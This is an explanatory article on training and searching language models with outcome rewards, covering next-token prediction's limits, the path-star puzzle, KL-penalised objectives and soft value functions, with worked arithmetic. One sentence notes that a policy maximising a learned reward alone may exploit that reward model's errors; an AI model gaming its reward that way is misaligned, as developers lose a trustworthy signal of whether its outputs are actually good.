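# Bringing outcome rewards into language-model reasoning: PPO, inference-time search and the value model

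## Background: tokens, policies, rewards and a small worked problem

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and produces text that continues it. Developers first train the network only to predict what comes next in an enormous body of existing writing. Someone who types in an algebra problem, however, wants the right answer.

An outcome reward is a score for a finished response, typically 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. According to Lambert's (2025) textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first models trained successfully on such scores, and the rest of the industry soon adopted the method. The underlying ideas are much older. They and most of the vocabulary come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning that studies how a system can use rewards to improve its decisions.

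### Tokens and chains of thought

Language models process text as *tokens*, which are chunks of text from a fixed list called the vocabulary. A token can be a single character, part of a word, a whole word or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *What are tokens and how to count them?* gives a rule of thumb for English of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per token. Tokens are case-sensitive and can include the space before a word, so "red" in the middle of a sentence, "Red" in the middle of a sentence and "Red" at the start of one are three different tokens.

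Most vocabularies come from byte-pair encoding, an algorithm that scans a large collection of text, finds the most common pair of neighbouring symbols, adds a new symbol for that pair, and repeats. *Large Language Models* (2026) gives a toy example in which the text at one stage is "dcddc". The most common pair is "dc", so a new symbol "e" replaces it and the text becomes "ede". After many thousands of merges, common words have their own tokens and rare words are split into several. Vocabularies have grown over time. According to *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-2 had about 50,000 tokens, Meta's Llama 3 has 128,000 and Google's Gemma 3 has 262,000.

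Given a prompt, the network computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary. A separate, much simpler program then picks one token, appends it to the text, and feeds the longer text back into the network to get new probabilities. The loop ends when the program picks a special end-of-sequence token or the response reaches a length limit. *Sampling* picks a token at random according to the probabilities, so a token with probability 0.3 is picked about three times in ten. *Greedy decoding* always picks the token with the highest probability. The same network can behave quite differently under the two rules.

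A *chain of thought* is the reasoning text that a model produces before its final answer. Lambert gives the example of a prompt that asks for the sum of all prime numbers less than 20. The chain of thought lists the eight primes and adds them one at a time (2 + 3 = 5, then 5 + 5 = 10, and so on), and the response ends with the answer, 77. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) got models to produce such text by putting a few worked solutions in the prompt, and suggested that it might help because problems that need more steps get more computation. Each extra token requires another pass through the network, and each intermediate result becomes input for the tokens that follow. Current reasoning models produce these chains without worked examples in the prompt, and on hard problems the chain can run to thousands of tokens.

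### Generation as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning has a standard way to describe a task. As Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, set it out, an agent observes a *state*, takes an *action*, receives a reward and moves to a new state, over and over, and its goal is to make the total reward as large as possible. The technical name for this set-up is a Markov decision process. Lambert illustrates it with a thermostat, and Han and Hu (2026), in *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, give the version for language models. Side by side they look like this:

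| | Thermostat | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| State | the room's temperature | the prompt plus all the text so far |
| Action | heater on or heater off | the next token |
| What happens next | the room warms or cools | the token joins the end of the text |
| Reward | 1 whenever the room is within 2° of the target, otherwise 0 | a single score when the response ends, 0 at every step before that |

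When a language model works alone on a problem, the current state and the chosen token fully determine the next state. All the randomness in a response therefore comes from the choice of tokens, whereas the thermostat is also subject to physics that it doesn't control. The state contains the whole response so far, so the next-token probabilities depend only on the state.

The timing of the reward makes the language task harder. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y$ for the complete response and $R(x, y)$ for the outcome reward. The reward for the action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is then

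$$r(s_t, a_t) = \begin{cases} R(x, y) & \text{if } a_t \text{ ends the response,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Many reinforcement-learning problems also use a discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. Here there is only one reward and no reason to prefer it early, so *Hista and Numca* (2026), like most work on language models, turns discounting off by setting the factor to 1. The total reward for the response is then just $R(x, y)$. A solution of 2,000 tokens involves 2,000 decisions but receives only this one reward, which isn't enough to tell which decisions made the difference.

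An action need not be a single token. *AlphaZero-Like Tree-Search can Guide Large Language Model Decoding and Training* (Feng, Wan and colleagues, 2023) allows an action to be either a token or a whole sentence. Sentences suit chain-of-thought problems, which already fall into steps, and they keep the number of decisions small. However, there are too many possible sentences to list, so one has to work with a handful of samples. Lambert notes that work on human feedback often treats the entire response as one action. All three choices describe the same text and the same reward, and it is normal to switch between them depending on what one wants to calculate.

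### Policies, rollouts and expected reward

A *policy* is a rule that gives each possible action a probability in each state. For a language model, that means a probability for each possible next token, given the text so far, which is exactly what the network computes. The model therefore is the policy, and the literature uses the two words more or less interchangeably. The usual symbol is $\pi$. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the probability of a complete response is a product:

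$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(y_1 \mid x) \times \pi(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times \pi(y_n \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{n-1}),$$

where $y_1$ is the first token of the response, $y_2$ is the second, and $n$ is the number of tokens. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has probability 0.36. Real responses are far longer, so any particular one is extremely improbable, even when the model gets the problem right nearly every time. Its success is spread over a vast number of different wordings.

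A *rollout* is one complete response, sampled from the policy until the end-of-sequence token. It can start from the prompt alone or from a partial response. Rollouts serve as the training data in reinforcement learning, where the policy generates responses and learns from the scores they receive. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts this with supervised fine-tuning, in which developers supply the example responses in advance.

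The scoring can be very simple. In Lambert's prime-number example, the model puts its final answer inside a marker, and a short program finds it and checks whether it equals 77. For code, the program runs the model's function on inputs with known outputs and gives a reward of 1 if every test passes, though some developers give partial credit for passing a fraction of the tests. *Beyond Pipelines* (2025), a survey of AI agents, counts low cost and high reliability as the main advantages of outcome rewards. However, that reliability covers only the outcome. The prime-number check ignores the reasoning, so a response that forgets a prime but still gets 77 because of a compensating addition error earns the same reward as a flawless one.

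One rollout tells us little about a policy, since the next might go the other way. The quantity of interest is the *expected reward*, the average over all the responses the policy could produce, each weighted by its probability:

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{x} p(x) \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x, y).$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of drawing problem $x$ from a collection of problems, and the inner sum runs over every response $y$ the policy could give. When the reward is 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, the expected reward is the probability that the policy answers correctly. Computing it by going through every response is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens allows more than $10^{510}$ sequences of just 100 tokens. In practice, one samples some rollouts and averages their rewards.

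Developers can use the outcome signal for *training*, which changes the model's weights, the numbers inside the network that determine its probabilities, so that successful responses become more likely. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is one training algorithm. They can also use the signal for *search*, which leaves the weights unchanged and chooses among the outputs the model could produce.

### A problem with two first steps

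How many three-digit numbers contain at least one 7? There are two natural ways to begin.

- **Step A** is to count the numbers with a 7 in each position and add up the counts.
- **Step B** is to count the numbers with no 7 at all and subtract from 900, the number of three-digit numbers.

Step A makes it easy to overcount. There are 100 numbers with a 7 in the hundreds place, 90 with a 7 in the tens place and 90 with a 7 in the units place, which makes 280. But that sum counts numbers such as 707 twice and 777 three times. A careful solver can correct for the overlaps and still reach the right answer. A mistake is much less likely after step B, because the solver only has to work out that 8 × 9 × 9 = 648 numbers have no 7 and subtract them from 900 to get the right answer, 252.

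Suppose a model has probability 0.7 of opening with step A and 0.3 of opening with step B, and its completions are correct 20% of the time after A and 90% of the time after B. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each step is about a sentence long, contains many tokens and can be phrased in many ways, so 0.7 is the combined probability of every opening that amounts to step A.

A rollout can then go four ways:

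| First step | Final answer | Probability | Outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | 1 |
| A | wrong | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | 0 |
| B | correct | 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 | 1 |
| B | wrong | 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 | 0 |

The expected reward is the total probability of the rows with reward 1:

$$0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.9 = 0.14 + 0.27 = 0.41.$$

So ordinary sampling solves the problem 41% of the time. An experimenter who knew none of these probabilities could estimate this figure by drawing 100 rollouts and counting the correct ones. The count would typically be within about five of 41.

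If the model always took the likelier first step, A, it would succeed 20% of the time. This rule would discard the 30% of rollouts that begin with B, which supplied almost two thirds of the correct answers. The 0.7 measures how often the model begins with A, not how often those solutions succeed. In this problem, the likelier first step leads to a correct answer less often.

The 20% figure is correct only if the rule applies to just the first step and the model samples everything afterwards as before. If the model decoded greedily to the end, it would produce the same response on every attempt, and its success rate on this problem would be either 0 or 100%.

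The 0.2 and the 0.9 are also expected rewards, but measured from a partial response instead of from the prompt. A function that returns such numbers is a value function. They can't be read directly from the model's next-token probabilities. To estimate them by brute force, one would have to sample many rollouts from the end of each first step and check what fraction reach 252.

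## Why next-token prediction is not the goal of reasoning

In the counting problem, the model started with the worse first step 70% of the time. Training that worked as intended could produce this behavior. If 70% of the solutions in the training text begin by counting the 7s in each position, a model that predicts the text perfectly will also begin that way 70% of the time.

This mismatch between likely text and correct answers is one objection to relying on next-token prediction for reasoning. Critics also argue that small errors accumulate until long answers are almost certain to be wrong, and that the usual training method can fail to teach planning at all. These objections rest on different assumptions, and some have held up better than others.

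### Cross-entropy and what minimises it

During pretraining, the network computes probabilities for the next token at every position in a passage, and the training program compares them with the token that actually follows. The penalty at each position is the negative (natural) logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that token. It is 0 if the probability was 1, 0.69 if it was one half, and 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. The average penalty is the *cross-entropy loss*. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, write it for a passage of $T$ tokens as

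$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \ldots, x_{t-1}).$$

To see where this loss is lowest, take a single context. Let $p(a)$ be the fraction of the time that token $a$ follows it in the training text, and let $q(a)$ be the model's probability for $a$. The average penalty in that context is

$$-\sum_a p(a)\log q(a) = -\sum_a p(a)\log p(a) + \sum_a p(a)\log\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}.$$

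The first sum on the right is the entropy of the text, which measures how unpredictable the text is and does not depend on the model. The second sum is the KL divergence, which measures how far $q$ is from $p$. It is zero when $q$ matches $p$ and positive otherwise, so the loss is lowest when the model reproduces the frequencies in the training text. This holds in every context, and the probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities, so a perfect predictor also reproduces the distribution of whole solutions.

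Suppose the choice between step A and step B is a single token, and 70% of the training solutions start with A. As before, completions are correct 20% of the time after A and 90% after B.

| Model's probability of opening with A | Average penalty for this choice | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.61 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 0.69 | 55% |
| 0.01 | 3.23 | 89% |

The model with the lowest loss is the worst of the three at solving the problem. A model that perfectly imitates solutions that are right 41% of the time will have the same accuracy.

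An imperfect imitator can't stray far from that figure either. For any quality score between 0 and 1, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, give the bound

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{imitator}}[r] \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{source}}[r] - D_H,$$

where $D_H$ is the Hellinger distance, another measure of the difference between two distributions, taken here over whole responses. The distance is the same in both directions, so swapping the two roles shows that the imitator can't beat its source by more than $D_H$. If the distance is 0.02, a model trained on our solutions will be right between 39% and 43% of the time.

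Likelihood and correctness are related, but only through the training text, because the loss contains no term for whether the answer is right. The model learns what follows each context, so a prompt that tends to precede good solutions in that text will tend to produce good solutions. Text by competent authors is therefore a useful target.

The loss also gives every position the same weight, $1/T$, regardless of how much the answer depends on the token there. Suppose the model gives two options equal probability when the text splits 70 to 30 between them. This mistake adds about 0.08 to the penalty, whether the options are steps A and B or the words "so" and "therefore". Correcting it for the two words has no effect on the answer, but correcting it for the two steps lowers the success rate from 55% to 41%.

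Equal weighting would do no further harm to a model that predicted the text perfectly, because every probability would match the text. Real models are imperfect, and the loss can fall while the errors that matter remain. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) cites measurements by Fang and colleagues in which only about 9% of tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. Models' perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) on those tokens had a correlation of about −0.96 with their performance on other tasks, while for the remaining 91% the correlation was close to zero. A token that depends on distant context isn't necessarily important to a solution, but the result suggests that an average over all tokens can hide most of what one wants to know.

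### Do errors compound?

The best-known objection concerns length. Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024), in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, trace it to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, among others, and give a minimal version. Suppose there is exactly one correct response of $n$ tokens, and that at each token the model has probability $\epsilon$ of departing from it. Then

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-\epsilon)^n.$$

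If each token has an independent 1% chance of being wrong, a 200-token response is entirely correct with probability $0.99^{200} \approx 0.13$. At 2,000 tokens, the probability falls to about $2 \times 10^{-9}$.

The arithmetic is right, but a maths problem has one correct answer and a vast number of solutions that reach it. The formula treats writing "hence" instead of "so" as a fatal error. It also assumes that no error can be repaired. A solver that has written 280 in the counting problem can notice that it counted 707 twice, subtract the 29 overlaps between pairs of positions, and add back 1 for 777 to get 252.

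Arbuzov and colleagues propose to split the tokens into $k$ key tokens, which carry the important decisions, and the rest:

$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k (1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k}.$$

If 18 of our 200 tokens are key, each with a 1% error rate, and errors elsewhere are harmless, the probability of success rises from 13% to 83%. With a 5% error rate on the key tokens, it is 40%. The formula correctly separates key tokens from the rest, but it is hard to use. Arbuzov and colleagues ran no new experiments, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured all three quantities on a single benchmark.

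In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether the error rate stays constant. They gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn they supplied one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best one in this experiment, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy on the whole task within 15 turns.

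If its error rate stayed constant, a model with 99% accuracy per step would have about a 50% chance of completing 69 steps without a mistake. These models did worse because their accuracy declined as they went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier outputs with a history containing a chosen share of errors. Even with an error-free history, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, which suggests that the models had trouble with long inputs. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose, so mistakes in a model's earlier outputs made new ones more likely. Larger models had the same problem.

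This effect suggests that the objection is too mild, but it disappeared in "thinking" models, which write a chain of thought before they answer. Sinha and colleagues also measured how many steps a model could carry out in a single turn. DeepSeek-V3 without a chain of thought failed at four steps, while its thinking counterpart R1 completed more than 100 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, completed more than 2,100. If GPT-5's error rate were constant, it would have to be about 0.03% per step, and each step takes several tokens, so the assumption of 1% per token is far too pessimistic for such a model on such a task.

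*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proved that errors from next-token training need not grow with the length of the response. The proof assumes that the model could represent the true distribution. Under that assumption, the distance between the learned and true distributions over whole responses shrinks as training examples accumulate, and the bound on that distance doesn't contain the response's length.

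Rohatgi and colleagues studied what happens when a model cannot represent the true distribution exactly, as may be the case when a model of limited size has to represent all the text on the internet. Next-token training can then produce a model whose squared distance from the true distribution grows in proportion to the length of the sequence, even though the same network could represent a much better one. They also proved that no objective that sums a loss for each token can avoid this in general.

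Compounding errors therefore make long tasks harder, but they don't set a fixed limit on the length of a correct solution. The limit depends on how often the model makes errors that matter and how often it repairs them, and both can change with training. Checking partial solutions and backtracking from wrong ones can also help.

### The path-star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan's own objection is that training can fail to produce a good next-token predictor in the first place. The compounding argument, by contrast, assumes that the model has learned to predict each next token well and makes only occasional errors.

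The proposed cause is *teacher forcing*, the standard way to train on example text. At every position, the training program supplies the true preceding tokens, even if the model would have written different ones. When the model later generates a response, it has to continue from its own tokens. Training can therefore be easier than generating a response, because part of the answer is already in the input.

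Their test is a puzzle called the path-star graph. Several separate paths, or arms, lead out from a central node, and the task is to write down the arm that ends at a given goal. Here is an example with two arms:

- 10 → 4 → 31 → 8 → 22
- 10 → 17 → 5 → 40 → 9

The prompt lists the links of the arms in random order (31→8, 17→5, 10→4, 40→9, 4→31, 10→17, 8→22, 5→40), followed by the start, 10, and the goal, 9. The correct response is 10, 17, 5, 40, 9.

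The only real decision is whether to go to 4 or 17 immediately after the start. Working backwards settles it, because the only link into 9 comes from 40, the only link into 40 from 5, and the only link into 5 from 17. A model that writes the path forwards has to do this calculation internally before it produces its first choice.

Under teacher forcing, the model can predict the later nodes without doing the calculation. When it has to predict 5, its input already contains 17, so it can find the link that starts with 17 and copy the other end. It can get 40 and then 9 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to cues from its trainer.

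Once the model has learned this shortcut, the later nodes no longer train it to do the backward calculation. Only the first node still requires that calculation, and a single target gives very little guidance. Suppose the model has to find the right sequence of four operations, with 10 candidates for each. There are 10,000 possible sequences, and one with three of the four operations right will still usually produce the wrong node, so the loss does not reflect how close it was. Bachmann and Nagarajan argue, without a formal proof, that under certain assumptions the search takes time exponential in the number of operations.

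They trained each model on 200,000 graphs of a single shape, with random node labels, and tested it on new graphs of the same shape. The results below are for GPT-2 Large, a pretrained model from 2019. The number of nodes per arm includes the start node.

| Graph | Chance | Standard training | Dummy prefixes | Reversed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 arms of 5 nodes | 50% | 48.9% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
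| 2 arms of 20 nodes | 50% | 49.2% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| 5 arms of 5 nodes | 20% | 19.4% | 99.0% | 99.6% |
| 10 arms of 5 nodes | 10% | 10.3% | 97.8% | 99.8% |
| 20 arms of 5 nodes | 5% | 3.5% | 0.0% | 99.9% |

With standard training, the model did no better than picking an arm at random. A small transformer trained from scratch and Mamba, which is recurrent, gave similar results, so the problem isn't specific to transformers. The models had learned the shortcut of following an arm from its first node, but not how to choose the right arm. When the experimenters supplied a random first node, the models followed that arm to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal, except on the graphs with 20 arms.

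The last two columns show attempts to fix this. For "dummy prefixes", Bachmann and Nagarajan used what they call teacherless training, which replaces the revealed part of the answer with meaningless tokens so that the model has to predict the entire path from the graph alone. This solved three of the five graph shapes with GPT-2 Large but worked much less well for the models trained from scratch. For "reversed path", they kept standard training and asked for the path from goal to start. Each node can then be found with a simple lookup, and the problem almost disappears.

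In another experiment, GPT-2 Large again scored at chance when trained to produce only the first node, so the first node is hard to learn by itself. The other targets could have helped the model learn it, but the shortcut makes them useless for that. An outcome reward would contain no more information about the first node than its label does, so outcome training would probably fail here too if the model had to answer without a chain of thought.

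Bachmann and Nagarajan also claim that no search procedure added afterwards could rescue such a model. That seems too strong for this puzzle. If a model spreads its probability evenly over five arms and follows each one accurately, ten rollouts will include the right path with probability $1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$, and a simple program can check which rollout ends at the goal. The claim is more convincing for a puzzle with a two-way choice at each of 20 steps, where a random guess succeeds about once in a million attempts.

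### Later remedies and rebuttals

Huang and colleagues replicated the basic failure in 2026. On graphs with two arms of five nodes, accuracy with next-token training stayed at 50% however much data they used. They then trained the same kind of model to predict two future tokens at each position, with a separate output for each, and accuracy reached 100% with 500,000 examples. From the start node, the model has to predict the node two steps ahead without seeing the one in between, so it can't use the shortcut for that prediction. At test time, the model still generates one token at a time.

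They also tested whether multi-token training helped only by blocking the shortcut. They used a binary tree, in which every step along the correct path involves a choice. The previous node no longer determines the next one, so there is no shortcut to block. Next-token training now improved with more data and larger models, which supports Bachmann and Nagarajan's diagnosis, but multi-token training was still better in most settings.

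The benefits were uneven on two less artificial tasks. In Countdown, where the aim is to combine given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose from 60.3% with next-token training to 64.9% with seven-token training. In 3-SAT, where the aim is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of logical conditions, it rose from 10.4% to 87.5%. The remedy may also have a drawback, since *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) found that several methods that predict multiple tokens made next-token prediction significantly worse.

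*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) is the main rebuttal. Frydenlund confirmed that models don't learn the original puzzle, even with only nine nodes and a constant supply of new graphs. But small changes to the training made it learnable, and most of them kept ordinary next-token prediction. These changes included randomly hiding or replacing part of the revealed answer, mixing arms of different lengths, and choosing the goal from anywhere along an arm instead of always using the end.

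The last change shows why this works. When the goal is next to the start, the first node the model has to predict is the goal. When the goal is two steps away, the model has to look back one link, and so on. The training data then contains easier problems that lead up to the full one, and the shortcut is still available. According to Frydenlund, the original puzzle lacks this breakdown into smaller tasks, and blocking the shortcut isn't necessary.

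Frydenlund also doubts that the puzzle tests planning. Some models had to write out which first node belonged with which end node before answering. They could identify both sets of nodes but usually couldn't connect them, and only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. Following an arm from one end to the other involves no choice, so this suggests that the hard part is reconstructing the arm.

The rebuttal has limits. None of Frydenlund's methods kept working as the graphs grew, and the largest graphs had only five arms or 15 nodes per arm. The models were also tiny. Still, *Looking beyond the next token* (2025) also supports the rebuttal. Its method inserts future goals into the training text without changing teacher forcing. On graphs with two arms of length 10, the model could complete the task by first generating its own subgoal.

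The path-star result shows that next-token training can fail on an easy problem. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) attributes the failure to optimisation under the next-token objective and calls the task a "minimal textbook adversarial example", which seems about right. Language models might still learn to plan from ordinary text, which contains problems of many sizes and often includes the steps of their solutions. Bachmann and Nagarajan note that their experiments didn't test very large models or establish which other tasks are affected.

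### What next-token prediction can do

Generating a response one token at a time does not prevent a model from reasoning well. By the chain rule of probability, any distribution over responses can be written as a product of next-token probabilities, including one that contains only correct solutions. A sufficiently powerful network could compute these probabilities, and sampling from them would then produce a correct solution every time.

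The chain rule guarantees that suitable probabilities exist, but not that training will find them. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on pairs of made-up keys and values, always with the key first. The next-token model recalled the value from the key 100% of the time and the key from the value 0% of the time. The chain rule applies in either order, but the model had learned only the order it was trained on. A model trained to predict randomly chosen parts of the text from the rest scored 100% in both directions.

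The chain rule also doesn't resolve the mismatch between likelihood and correctness, which has to be addressed by changing the training text. This objection is the most secure of the three because it holds even for a perfect learner with unlimited data.

Suppose developers sample many solutions to the counting problem, discard the wrong ones, and train on the rest with the same cross-entropy loss. Of the solutions that remain, 0.14/0.41, or 34%, open with step A and 66% open with step B. All of them are correct, so a perfect imitator would now always be right. A real model might learn the new mix of first steps more easily than it learns to avoid overcounting. If only the first step changes, the success rate becomes

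$$0.34 \times 0.2 + 0.66 \times 0.9 \approx 0.66.$$

This is a large improvement on 41%, but still well short of the 90% that the model would get by always opening with B. An objective that maximised expected reward would favour that strategy.

The intermediate steps in the training data matter as well as the answer. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) discusses theoretical results showing that next-token prediction can efficiently learn any yes-or-no function that a computer can calculate efficiently, provided the training data contains a perfect chain of thought. In the reversed path-star puzzle, for example, ordinary training succeeds once the backward steps appear in the text. Either a person has to write such steps or the model has to discover them.

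Outcome training is a way to discover them, but it begins with rollouts from the pretrained model. If none of those rollouts is correct, every reward is 0 and there is nothing to reinforce. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) demonstrated this with an artificial task in which each step of the solution depends on earlier ones. Supervised training on a small dataset didn't solve the task, and standard reinforcement learning afterwards rarely earned a reward. Training succeeded when the researchers first supplied most of a correct solution, so the model only had to complete the end, and then gradually revealed less of it.

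## The outcome objective and what its best solution requires

A policy trained only to maximise expected reward on the counting problem could write the same correct solution, word for word, on every attempt and score 1 each time. Developers usually want a higher success rate without losing the other things the pretrained model does well. The standard objective therefore subtracts a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy*, which is normally the model as it was before outcome training or search.

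### Expected reward with a penalty

For a prompt $x$ and a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the objective is

$$J_\beta(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, R(x,y) \;-\; \beta \sum_y \pi(y \mid x) \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

The second sum is the KL divergence of $\pi$ from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. If every response the new policy writes is twice as likely as it was under the reference policy, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted per unit of divergence. At $\beta = 0.5$, that doubling subtracts about 0.35 from the objective, so it is worthwhile only if it raises the success rate by more than about 35 percentage points.

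Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) argue in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that without the KL penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the responses with the highest reward. They cite work on translation, summarisation, code generation and other tasks in which this kind of training made the output less fluent and less varied. Even a perfect reward would lead to the same collapse. Arguably, a maths problem needs only one good solution, and Korbak and colleagues accept that there is a case for this view in tasks such as translation. But they point out that the spread of a model's answers is also useful, because it indicates how uncertain the model is.

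When the reward comes from a learned model, the penalty also helps keep the policy from exploiting that model's errors. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that this may happen when a policy maximises the learned reward alone.

### The best policy

The objective has an exact solution. Multiply each response's reference probability by $e^{R/\beta}$, then divide by the total so that the probabilities sum to 1:

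$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

To see why this is the best policy, take logarithms and rearrange to get

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Substituting this for the reward in $J_\beta$ cancels the reference policy and leaves an identity that Zhang (2026) states as a lemma in *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization*:

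$$J_\beta(\pi) = \beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$. The second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and negative otherwise. So $\pi^*$ is the unique best policy, and any other policy falls short of it by $\beta$ times its divergence from $\pi^*$.

With a reward of 1 or 0, the formula multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and leaves the proportions among the correct responses as they were. At $\beta = 0.5$ the multiplier is $e^2 \approx 7.39$. For the counting problem this gives:

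| First step | Final answer | Reference probability | Weight | Product | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | correct | 0.14 | 7.39 | 1.03 | 0.29 |
| A | wrong | 0.56 | 1 | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| B | correct | 0.27 | 7.39 | 2.00 | 0.55 |
| B | wrong | 0.03 | 1 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The products add up to $Z = 3.62$. The probability of opening with step B rises from 0.30 to 0.56, and the success rate rises from 41% to 84%. Other values of $\beta$ give other compromises:

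| $\beta$ | Opens with B | Success rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| towards infinity | 30% | 41% | 0 |
| 1 | 45% | 65% | 0.12 |
| 0.5 | 56% | 84% | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | 66% | 99.99% | 0.89 |
| towards 0 | 66% | 100% | 0.89 |

When $\beta$ is very large, the penalty for moving away from the reference policy outweighs any gain in reward, so the best policy is the reference policy itself. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the wrong responses lose all their probability, but 34% of responses still open with step A. Sampling many solutions from the reference policy and discarding the wrong ones gives the same mix. Among all policies that are always correct, this one is the closest to the reference policy. When $\beta$ is exactly zero, closeness no longer matters, and a policy that always opens with B is just as good.

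Because the formula multiplies the reference policy's probabilities, a solution that the reference policy would never write still has probability zero. Very rare solutions also stay rare unless $\beta$ is small. At $\beta = 0.5$, for example, a success rate of one in a million rises only to about seven in a million.

### The soft value function

The formula gives the probability of a complete response, but a language model has to choose the next token before it knows how the response will end. The missing quantity is the *soft value function*. For a partial response $s$, which includes the prompt, it is

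$$V^*(s) = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid s)}\!\left[e^{R(x,y)/\beta}\right].$$

The expectation averages over the ways the reference policy might complete $s$. Once the response is finished, nothing is left to average, so $V^*$ equals the reward. At the prompt, $V^*$ equals $\beta \log Z(x)$, the highest score any policy can achieve on the objective.

To find how often the best policy produces a given beginning $s$, add up $\pi^*$ over all the responses that start that way. The sum contains the reference policy's probability of writing $s$, multiplied by the average in the definition of $V^*(s)$, so

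$$\pi^*(s \mid x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(s \mid x)\, e^{(V^*(s) - V^*(x))/\beta}.$$

Choi, Jang and colleagues (2026) prove this in *Group-Normalized Implicit Value Optimization for Language Models*. Now let $s'$ be $s$ with one more token, $a$. Dividing the formula for $s'$ by the formula for $s$ gives the rule for that token:

$$\pi^*(a \mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)\, e^{(V^*(s') - V^*(s))/\beta}.$$

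A token becomes more likely if it raises the soft value and less likely if it lowers it. When these factors are multiplied along a whole response, every intermediate value cancels, leaving only $e^{(R - V^*(x))/\beta}$, the factor for the complete response. *Privileged Likelihood Is Not Automatically Value* (2026) describes these relationships as standard and adds that a final reward doesn't by itself determine how to divide the credit among tokens. The division here comes from the choice to stay close to a particular reference policy.

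The same rule works for steps of many tokens. In the counting problem at $\beta = 0.5$, the soft value is 0.643 at the prompt, 0.412 after step A and 0.955 after step B. The probability of B becomes

$$0.30 \times e^{(0.955 - 0.643)/0.5} \approx 0.30 \times 1.87 \approx 0.56,$$

which matches the calculation from complete responses. After B, the best policy succeeds 98.5% of the time, and after A it succeeds 65% of the time.

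### Soft values and ordinary values

The ordinary value of step A under the reference policy is 0.2, because that policy succeeds in 20% of completions from A. The soft value is 0.41, about twice as large, because the best policy continues to reweight tokens after the first step. It reaches a 65% success rate after A, at a divergence of 0.47 from the reference policy, and $0.65 - 0.5 \times 0.47$ gives the soft value.

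$V^*$ also differs from the ordinary value of the policy being trained. The ordinary value changes whenever the weights change, and PPO's critic has to keep up with it. $V^*$ depends only on the reference policy, the reward and $\beta$, so it stays fixed as long as they do. Zhang shows that the formula recovers $\pi^*$ with soft values, but that reweighting tokens by their ordinary advantages generally gives a different policy.

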